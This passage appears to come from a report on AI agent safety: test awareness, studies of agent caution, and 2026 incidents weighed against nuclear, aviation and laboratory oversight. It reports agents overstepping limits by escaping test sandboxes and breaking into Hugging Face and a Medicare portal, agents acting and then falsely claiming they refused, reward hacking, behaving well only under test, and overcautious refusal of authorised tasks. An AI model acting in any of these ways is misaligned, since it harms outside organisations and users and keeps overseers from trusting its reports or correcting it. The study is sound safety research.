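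Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule deliberately, but a language model could acquire a similar one without anyone writing it. If training rewards good behaviour in recognisable tests, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gets the same reward as one that always behaves well. Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting tests. This does not show that they behave differently in use, but it makes a good test result weaker evidence that they will behave well there.

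To see by how much, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous disposition. A safe model always passes the test, and so does a dangerous model that recognises it. A dangerous model that does not recognise the test fails half the time. The table gives the chance that the model is dangerous after it has passed, assuming that it recognises each test independently of the others.

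| Share of tests that a dangerous model recognises | After one passed test | After ten passed tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 6.2% |

If a dangerous model would recognise 90% of the tests, ten passes give the developer little reassurance. The developer would need about 56 passes to bring the chance that its model is dangerous down to 0.6%, whereas ten would be enough if a dangerous model would recognise only half the tests. If all the tests share a feature that gives them away, test awareness becomes a common-cause failure of the tests, and even 1,000 passes might add no reassurance.

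Test awareness can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. A model might attack a simulated power station because it thinks the simulation is a game, yet leave a real one alone. A developer who sees the attack cannot be sure that the model would attack a real station. The result is still worth acting on, because a model that is careless whenever it believes nothing is real could mistake a real system for a simulated one.

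Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise build tests from records of real work and monitor the model after release. They can compare how it behaves when a task looks like a test and when the same task does not, and search inside the model for signs that it distinguishes the two. But for situations too dangerous to test, they need protections that would work even if the test results were wrong, such as withholding passwords or keeping dangerous equipment off the network.

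## Whether AI agents show the caution people show before irreversible actions

A company has to give an agent the access its job requires. The pharmacy chain's agent needs permission to delete in order to remove duplicate records, so the chain depends partly on how the agent uses that permission. A careful employee would check which database was open, ask a colleague about two records that looked almost alike, and keep both if nobody knew whether they were duplicates. Whether agents are this careful is a separate question from how well people guard them.

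### Why trial and error is not enough

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut uses a problem called Heaven or Hell to explain the basic difficulty with irreversible actions. A learner chooses between two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other gives 0. The learner finds out which is which only after pressing one, and the choice can't be undone. If it presses the left button with probability p, its average reward is p when the left button gives the 1 and 1 − p when the right one does. One of these numbers is always a half or less, so no method of choosing can guarantee a better average than tossing a coin.

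Most learning algorithms with a mathematical guarantee try every kind of behaviour, and the guarantee assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter dropped that assumption and studied agents that are certain to end up behaving as well as possible in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying new things, and they proved that, under an assumption about how dangerous its environment is, it will almost certainly be destroyed or disabled.

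People avoid dangerous trial and error by learning from one another. Adults tell children which mushrooms are poisonous, and a trainee surgeon works beside someone who can take over. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent that similarly leaves its exploring to a mentor.

Plaut and colleagues proved a related result about an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. The agent mostly relies on what it has learned, but asks when the situation is too different from those it has seen. Over a long period, both its requests for help and the total reward it loses compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in its first million. The theorem guarantees that requests become rarer and that the agent's average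 performance approaches the mentor's, though not necessarily at that rate. An agent that kept running a fixed risk of ending up in Hell could not meet this standard, because it would lose reward at every step after it got there.

The theorem assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations, but less reliably as they become less similar. It also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic, and it limits how complex the learned behaviour can be. If the mentor misunderstands the database, an agent that does nearly as well as the mentor will also misunderstand it.

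Liaw and Plaut studied an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act, which always brings a reward of 0. When it declines, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted, so an agent that always declined would never improve. Their solution is for the agent to act first in familiar situations and gradually move to less familiar ones. This works if rewards do not drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. Suppose acting brings a reward of 1 in a familiar situation, and the reward can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance from it. Acting is then safe within half a unit, because the reward cannot fall below 0, and the agent can use what it learns there to work out how much further it can go.

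Computer systems often break this assumption. The pharmacy chain's live database and its test copy have similar names, but a command that is harmless in the test copy is disastrous in the live database. An agent that judged similarity by how the two screens looked would consider them almost identical. The proof also assumes that situations arrive at random, whereas an agent's own actions often determine what it faces next. Finally, the proof requires that declining to act is safe, which is not true if the agent has already made half of a change.

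### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose an agent gains 1 if it acts and is right, loses L if it acts and is wrong, and gets 0 if it declines. If its chance of being right is p, the average result of acting is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If a mistake would do no more harm than a success would do good, the agent should act whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the harm would be nine times as large as the good, the agent needs to be 90% sure before acting, and if it would be 1,000 times as large, the agent needs to be 99.9% sure.

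The agent should require even more confidence before acting if it can ask someone. Suppose a supervisor always knows the right action, and interrupting them reduces the payoff by 0.1. Asking then yields 0.9, so the agent should act alone only if it is more than 99.99% sure. As the loss L grows without limit, the thresholds with and without the option to ask both approach certainty, so the rule is of no practical use when nobody will put a figure on the loss.

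Even when people can estimate the loss from a mistake, it is harder to know how likely an agent is to be right. Suppose a correct action gains 1 and a mistake loses 1,000. An agent that is 99.95% confident in each action expects to gain about 0.5 each time, but if it is actually right 99% of the time, it loses about 9 on average. Errors in confidence do not cancel out, because an agent that acts whenever it expects a gain will act when it is overconfident and decline when it is underconfident. Checking its confidence is also slow. It takes about 3,000 actions without a mistake to show that an agent is right at least 99.9% of the time.

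A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets, using the probability each model gave its chosen answer as its confidence. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated, but models trained further for conversation were not. Among the conversational models, the more capable ones were no better calibrated than the rest.

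But the conversational models' confidence was informative. If a model is always 90% confident when right and 80% when wrong, its confidence levels are inaccurate, but they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. In the experiment, confidence predicted correctness better in more capable models. A developer could therefore ignore the formula and set the threshold from a record of past answers. This should work for common mistakes, but it is hard to collect a record of rare and serious ones. The experiment also used single questions, whereas an agent can make a small wrong assumption early in a task and base many later steps on it.

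### Teaching agents to ask or quit

An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations has to be able to recognise them. Plaut and colleagues tested this with CoinRun, the video game in which an AI trained to collect a coin at the end of each level still ran to the end after researchers moved the coin. They let such an agent hand the rest of a level to an expert at any moment, and compared several ways of deciding when to do so.

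Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. The two best methods were simple. One asked for help when the agent gave no single move a high probability. The other asked at random, with the same probability at every moment, so the agent was more likely to have asked the longer it went without finishing. The random method works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If there had been a cliff instead of a wall, the agent would often have reached it before asking. Plaut suspects that the detection methods failed because a small yellow coin in a new place is a much subtler change than the ones researchers usually study.

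Language models can follow written instructions about when to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks that involved simulated bank accounts, medical records, door locks and other tools. The requests were innocent but left out something important, such as which Alice Smith to let in for a delivery. Each model attempted every task three times, once with ordinary instructions, once with a mention that it could quit, and once with an order to quit if it could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

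Mentioning the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The order raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the order, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Its helpfulness hardly changed, which is less surprising given that it had been only about 1 out of 3. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The effects varied widely between models, however. GPT-4o lost 0.31 points of helpfulness, and a small Llama model never quit.

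The experiment does not show that quitting caused the improvement. The order also told the agents to act carefully, and no group of agents received a similar warning without the option to quit. Plaut, who took part in the study, acknowledges this and plans to add the comparison.

Instructions to be cautious can also stop an agent from doing authorised work. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on tasks involving staff records and computer systems. In 120 of the tasks, some necessary information or permission was missing, and in another 24 nothing was. When GPT-4o was given a written policy requiring caution, it blocked 83% of hazardous actions, up from 53%, but completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, down from 19. Claude Opus 4.6 completed seven without the policy and two with it. Some models kept asking for confirmation that the user had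 already given. With the policy, however, GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models became both safer and more useful.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian got better results from an ordinary program that checked each action before it took effect. The program looked for missing details, tried to confirm the state of the system, and asked a separate model whether the user had approved the action. With these checks, all seven models blocked between 87% and 91% of hazardous actions and completed between 75% and 92% of authorised ones. The completion rates are imprecise because each of the 24 tasks counts for about four percentage points. The result suggests some of the caution people want from an agent is easier to build into the software around it than into the agent itself. Banks likewise use software that stops human clerks from making a payment without an account number.

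### Stopping at the right moment

An agent can score well on a test that measures only caution by refusing everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask. It gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25%.

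The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back correctly in only 59.1% of those that did not. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. Better models were not reliably more restrained. Newer Claude and Gemini versions were better at holding back than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek versions were better at acting but worse at holding back.

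People usually take more care over a decision if they cannot reverse it. Liu and colleagues found no clear sign of this extra care in agents. The models correctly held back 58.5% of the time in tasks where the agent could change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, compared with 61.8% in tasks that only asked for information.

When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, seven models cancelled the flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not contain enough money. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent did what it should not have done and then claimed to have refused. These false claims are especially harmful because they leave the user with no reason to look for damage.

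The scores are somewhat harsh because Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure when the agent held back but did not clearly tell the user, which happened in a further 17.8% of these tasks. Language models wrote the tasks, although three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94% of them to be well designed. The experiment also compared agents with an ideal rather than with people, who also cancel flights too early.

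Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame agents' lack of caution on how developers train and test them. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident ones, and most tests reward only finished tasks. The researchers cite a benchmark for web agents that gave zero both to an agent that stopped and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. An agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets full marks, so training on such scores teaches it to guess.

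### What an agent can see

A person about to cancel a booking needs some reason to suspect a mistake. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) varied that reason for AI agents by changing only what their searches returned. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. The agent cannot undo a cancellation, and there may be two passengers with that name. The study tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 16 such tasks.

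| What the search returns | Earlier agents that act | Newest models that act |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were much more careful than the earlier ones. When the search count included a second record, they always opened it and never acted. More reasoning may partly explain this. One older model opened the second record in under 10% of runs when it reasoned briefly and in over 90% when it reasoned at length. With the note, however, the newest models were overly cautious and rarely acted even when only one record existed.

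None of this helped when the search gave no sign of a second record, and Zhao and colleagues prove that it could not have. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one passenger or two, the agent will act equally often in both cases unless it asks the user first. An instruction to be careful can only make it act less often in both cases.

The researchers then tested agents in a simulated shop whose search tool returned only the first customer with a given name and postcode. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

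Zhao and colleagues fixed this by changing the tool to ask for a street address when two customers matched, and to return nothing until the address fitted one of them. As long as the user knew the address and gave it truthfully, the agent could not reach the wrong account. Agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer matched. Like a plug that fits only the right socket, the changed tool guards against the error without relying on the agent's judgement.

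People also rely on being able to undo a mistake. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier agents that a restore tool was available. The agents that had previously held back acted more often, which is reasonable if somebody checks the result. But a restore tool is little use to a user who doesn't know that anything went wrong, and 11 of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two told the user about the second record at most half the time.

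### Judging an action wrong and still choosing it

Language models can choose actions that they judge to be forbidden, which a careful employee normally would not do. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three freely available models the same situations and asked them either to judge whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked, or to choose their next action. In 60 test cases, the action was possible but against the rules. The three models correctly judged that it should be blocked but still preferred it in 16, 35 and 60 of those cases, respectively.

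Chen and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that a model loses information about the rule while choosing an action. They trained a simple program to distinguish allowed from forbidden actions using the model's internal numbers during the safety question. The program could still partly do so with the numbers from the moment of choice. The researchers then changed those numbers in the direction that made the model more likely to answer "block". This strongly affected the model's answer to the safety question, but its effect on the choice of action was less than 4% of the effect of a change aimed directly at the choice.

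Better training in recognising unsafe actions may not make an agent avoid them. However, telling the model in its instructions that the action was blocked strongly affected which action it chose. A company could therefore ask the model separately whether an action is safe and have an ordinary program enforce the answer. The evidence is limited to three mid-sized models, and Chen and colleagues measured which action a model preferred in a simulated workspace, not what it did in a real one.

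Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, found a similar gap in agents that carried out their actions. They gave 14 recent models 365 tasks in which the agent, or an earlier one, had already done the work correctly. The work was then blamed for a later problem. The agent could find evidence supporting the work but not the facts that would settle the matter, so it should have left the work alone and asked for those facts.

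In one case, the head of a company's computer systems complained of a certificate error (browsers could not confirm a website's identity) and blamed an approved setting. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the setting after finding that there was no replacement certificate and that the deletion would turn off the site's encrypted connections.

The share of runs in which models damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7. Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the change. Stronger models did less damage, but they had often cited the evidence in favour of the work before damaging it, as Claude Opus 5 did in more than half of its damaging runs. Across all 14 models, agents used the evidence less well when they had just finished and checked the work themselves than when they had inherited it with saved records.

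These results expose a weakness in relying on a mentor. In many of the tasks, the person who is wrong is a manager, whom an agent would normally ask for help. An agent trained to defer to people may ask more often when it is unsure, but it may also give way too easily when it is right, a problem airlines had with junior crew.

Mao and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. A rule requiring the agent to have new, checkable evidence before undoing finished work reduced the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. The share fell to 12% with a program that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action, and to 11% when the program acted only if the agent seemed to be giving in without evidence. But every accusation in the experiment was false, so an agent that never changed anything would have caused no damage. Nobody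 yet knows how often these remedies would stop an agent from repairing a real mistake.

### Caution in the developers' own rules

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave and use these documents in training. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to take special care before destructive actions, since that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay. It also asks them to avoid wasting time waiting during long tasks, for instance by making choices that people can reverse. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to stay within the scope a user has agreed to and to limit unwanted side effects.

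These are close to the rules a sensible employer would give a new employee, and they weigh caution against delay. Claude models were among the most restrained in Liu and colleagues' tests and in Mao and colleagues', as one would expect if the constitution had an effect. But Claude Opus 4.6 also refused most of the authorised tasks that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave it. The experiments do not show how well the rules work, because the companies' models differ in too many other ways to attribute any of these results to the constitution.

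Besides having a good rule, an agent must notice when it applies. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that even a correct judgement may have little influence on the agent's choice. Liu and colleagues found that when a warning sign appeared only during a task, agents had already seen it in 74% of the cases where they failed to stop.

### Careless agents and unwilling ones

Nearly all the failures in these experiments look like carelessness. An agent cancels the wrong flight because it did not check, and it gains nothing from the mistake. An uncooperative agent would be a different problem, because it might ask for help with every harmless decision and not mention the harmful one.

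Carelessness and unwillingness can look alike in an agent. One that transfers money and then claims to have refused may be hiding what it did, or it may have produced a standard refusal without keeping track of its own actions. Giving the agent better information is one way to tell them apart. A careless agent should make fewer mistakes when a search lists both passengers, as the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study did, while an unwilling agent might use the extra information to choose when to act.

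Plaut accepts that an unwilling agent would misreport its uncertainty, so he argues that asking for help should be part of the training that gives an agent its aims, not a way to catch a bad agent later. If developers leave the agent uncertain about its true objective, it has a reason to ask, because it can learn more from the answer about what it should be doing.

Joe Carlsmith, who gave a talk on AI motives in December 2025, doubts that uncertainty can keep an agent cooperative for long. An agent that is unsure what people want may let them correct it because it expects to learn from the correction. But a capable agent may eventually learn enough to stop needing correction, or settle the question in a way that people dislike. On this view, uncertainty makes an agent cooperative only if its aims were already roughly right. Plaut's approach could still be useful for current agents, which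 still have much to learn about what their users want.

Carlsmith's talk is about whether an AI needs human-like motives before people can trust it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would create a world worthless to people. Carlsmith finds the claim about strange drives plausible. He shows private reasoning in which an OpenAI model, deciding whether to cheat on a task, keeps repeating "they parted illusions". But he points out that models learn from human writing, which makes human ideas of good and bad available to them, and that companies have not found it very hard to train reasonable assistants. He argues that people who count every strange episode as evidence of danger should also count the many uneventful ones as evidence of safety.

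Carlsmith objects more strongly to the step from strange motives to disaster. That step assumes that people will end up with an AI that has unlimited power, which few people would trust a human with either. He wants developers to aim for an AI that follows instructions safely. It could refuse an order it found abhorrent, as a conscientious objector does, while still letting people retrain it or shut it down. He knows of no good argument that this kind of safety requires exactly the right values. But he admits that an AI that pursues a long-term goal with great persistence has a reason to resist being shut down, and that developers must find a way to remove or outweigh that reason.

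The experiments on caution support part of this view. The newest models in Zhao and colleagues' study check a counted record every time, more consistently than most people do, and then almost always act when the search shows no sign of another. Few human clerks behave like that, but a company can plan for it by making sure that its search tools never hide a second record. To trust an agent with a particular job, people need to know where its caution fails, but it doesn't have to fail in the same places as human caution.

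If an agent had human-like motives, people could still guess more of those places from their own experience. With a less familiar mind, they have to find the places by testing, and tests reveal carelessness much more readily than unwillingness. Until developers can tell the two apart, the better protection for the pharmacy chain is to hide records instead of deleting them, because that works the same whether the agent misread the database's name or knew which one it had opened.

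## Whether AI companies can work as reactor operators and airlines do

For a pharmacy chain to hide records instead of deleting them, someone there must foresee the danger and have the authority to delay the project. Most other safeguards also need an organisation where staff report mistakes, managers let outsiders inspect the work, and someone can stop it.

David Robinson expects the habits of airlines and power plants to carry over to AI companies, as do Kroll and colleagues, because people under pressure behave much the same everywhere. Steven Byrnes thinks AI companies lack the skill, culture and time for such work, and mostly lack the desire too. Other industries have tried to police themselves, with mixed results. AI companies' self-policing was tested in 2026, when their agents broke into other organisations' computers.

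### How nuclear companies inspect one another

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The same kind of valve stuck open there 18 months later, and the operators made the same mistake.

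American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, writes in the Los Angeles Times that the utilities realised one company's poor performance could destroy public confidence in all of them. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj writes that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. He calls today's AI companies hostages of one another, much as the political scientist Joseph Rees described nuclear companies in a 1994 book on INPO.

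INPO sends about 20 people, some of them from other utilities, to each plant roughly every two years. They watch the operators and maintenance crews for about two weeks and then grade the plant. INPO presents the grades at a closed annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so an executive with a poor grade has to face colleagues whose business depends on his plant. The industry's insurer also charges more to cover plants with poor grades. Between visits, INPO collects reports of faults and near misses, warns other plants about the important ones, and later checks whether they acted on the warnings.

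In 2010 James Ellis, who then led INPO, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that in the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2010, he said, it typically went a year without an automatic shutdown and produced over 91%.

Nobody knows how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility joined, so researchers have no outsiders to compare them with, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same years. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Inspectors from INPO and the government had visited the plant while the damage was growing.

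INPO cannot close a plant. For years it complained to the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about the company's management of the plant, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty, and shut the plant down. INPO then sent a harsh report to the company's directors, and the company's top executives left. The other utilities' disapproval mattered much more once the owner needed the government's permission to restart.

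### Reports that pilots can afford to make

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

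Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, funds the system, but NASA runs it and removes names before anyone else sees the reports. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a reason to report even mistakes that nobody else noticed.

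NASA has received more than two million reports, but the total is a poor measure of safety. Reporting is voluntary, so the number could rise because people make more mistakes or because they are more willing to report them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team provides better evidence. Its members are American airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators, who use shared incident data to choose safety measures. The team estimates that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% in the ten years to 2008. Better cockpit warning equipment accounts for some of that drop, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the reports.

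### Promises without inspectors

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary industry bodies can make AI safer. They chose two industries in which such bodies have a good record, but the record is worse in the chemical industry.

After the gas leak at Bhopal, American chemical makers feared new laws and public anger, much as the nuclear utilities had. Their trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required members to adopt its codes of good practice. In a 2000 study, the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using ten years of official data on toxic emissions. They found no sign that members had improved faster, and some evidence that they had improved more slowly. In those years the association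 neither sent inspectors nor expelled companies that ignored the codes, so a company could join for the reputation without changing anything.

King and Lenox measured pollution, which mostly harms people outside the company. A 2013 study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents at members' plants. One explanation is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes. If that is right, self-regulation by AI companies should prevent failures that hurt the companies themselves more effectively than failures that hurt outsiders.

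Even compulsory checks can come to depend too much on the company being checked. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. Airliners became very safe under such arrangements. But the FAA also let Boeing approve the 737 MAX flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Congressional investigators found a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who approved work for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

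The government also made a poor decision. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

### What happened in 2026

The Hugging Face attack began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computers. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI writes that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after an alert on 27 June, the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity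 brought down an internal service. The security team repaired the service without understanding what the message board meant, and the tests resumed.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI began to investigate its own agents only after another alert on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

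OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had broken into three real organisations during exercises run with a contractor, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The third eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the other.

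In August, while collecting records for outside investigators, Anthropic found a case from January that the search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had attacked real systems during testing, as Axios notes. In August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

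In the Australian case, OpenAI had given an internal agent a more ordinary task, researching medical spending. When the agent could not get unpublished data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, but did not reach patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the break-in to 19 June, based on documents released in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public.

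| Incident | Break-in | Company knows | Company tells those affected | Public learns of the company's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for two of the three | 30 July |
| Anthropic's earlier case | January | August | By September | September |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

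Australian officials were slow too. Nobody at the agency read OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. No Australian security agency had detected the break-in. But OpenAI had already taken at least four weeks to send the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay "way too long", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

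OpenAI did not publicly report another episode until outsiders found it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the omission the next day and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. It later gave itself six working days to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation.

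Aviation expects pilots to report roughly that quickly, but it offers them a waiver from penalties in return. The Australian inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and Alabama's attorney general has demanded documents about the Hugging Face attack. A company that expects prosecution has a reason to report late and say little. Governments could reduce penalties for companies that report promptly, while still making them pay for the damage. They would also need to punish concealment heavily, because an AI company may be the only one that knows what its agent did.

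### Familiar causes and new ones

An INPO inspector would recognise many of these failures. One OpenAI team saw the agents exchanging messages, but the people in charge of the July repairs did not understand what this meant, just as a warning from Davis-Besse never reached the operators who needed it. Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about something that either could have checked. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence in these tests, the setup of the test environment.

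Both companies also protected their products better than their experiments. OpenAI had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The nuclear industry had a much worse accident of this kind at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during a test for which the operators had switched off some of the safety systems.

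Training can make an AI agent more dangerous in a way that has no close equivalent in a reactor. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded a model for exploiting flaws in its training environment, which encouraged the model to do so again. Anthropic tested this kind of effect by training a model on 80 tasks that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models misbehaved as much.

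Agents also reacted badly to impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. People also cheat when managers set targets they cannot meet, so part of the remedy is familiar. OpenAI now trains its models to say when a task is broken, and Anthropic asks its contractors to confirm that every task has a solution.

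Investigators may also have less reliable evidence for AI incidents than for air accidents. Flight recorders collect data that isn't biased in the aircraft's favor, whereas Anthropic's investigators relied on what its models had written while they worked. In July the investigators reported that the models had believed they were in a simulation, but Anthropic has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. When the investigators reran parts of the malicious software task with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitoring program that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that the attack was simulated.

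Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, so an ordinary inspection might have been enough to prevent those incidents. OpenAI had isolated and tested its environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, but OpenAI also had seven weeks of warnings. An organisation that stopped work at the first serious warning could have avoided the attack without understanding why the models behaved as they did.

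### The record of biological laboratories

Researchers who handle dangerous microbes also work in sealed spaces, under rules that assume their equipment will work and that they know what they are containing. A 2023 review by Blacksell and colleagues found published reports of 309 laboratory infections worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of microbes from laboratories. The real numbers are certainly higher, because many laboratories are not required to publish their accidents.

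Several known cases resemble those of 2026. In 2004 two researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS, a severe lung disease, although neither had knowingly worked with live virus. Colleagues had probably failed to kill the virus in material that the researchers then treated as harmless. The infection spread to seven other people, one of whom died. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it treated a test environment as sealed without checking.

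In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease reached English farms from a site at Pirbright that a government institute shared with a vaccine company. The virus probably escaped through old, leaking drains, and the organisations on the site had long disagreed about who should pay to repair them. In any industry, organisations that share premises or contractors can each believe that a protection is someone else's responsibility. A contractor that tests models for several AI companies could also repeat one mistake at all of them.

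Laboratories show that containment can fail for decades through ordinary errors, even among trained people who know the danger. A researcher who pricks a finger may be the only witness, and nobody counts how many times researchers handled the same microbe safely. AI companies, by contrast, record what their agents do and can search the records afterwards, as Anthropic did, so they could publish the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. Most laboratories cannot do this. However, harm from AI agents may be harder to notice. An infected researcher usually falls ill and sees a doctor, while several of the organisations that AI agents attacked did not notice anything.

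### Whether the companies can stop

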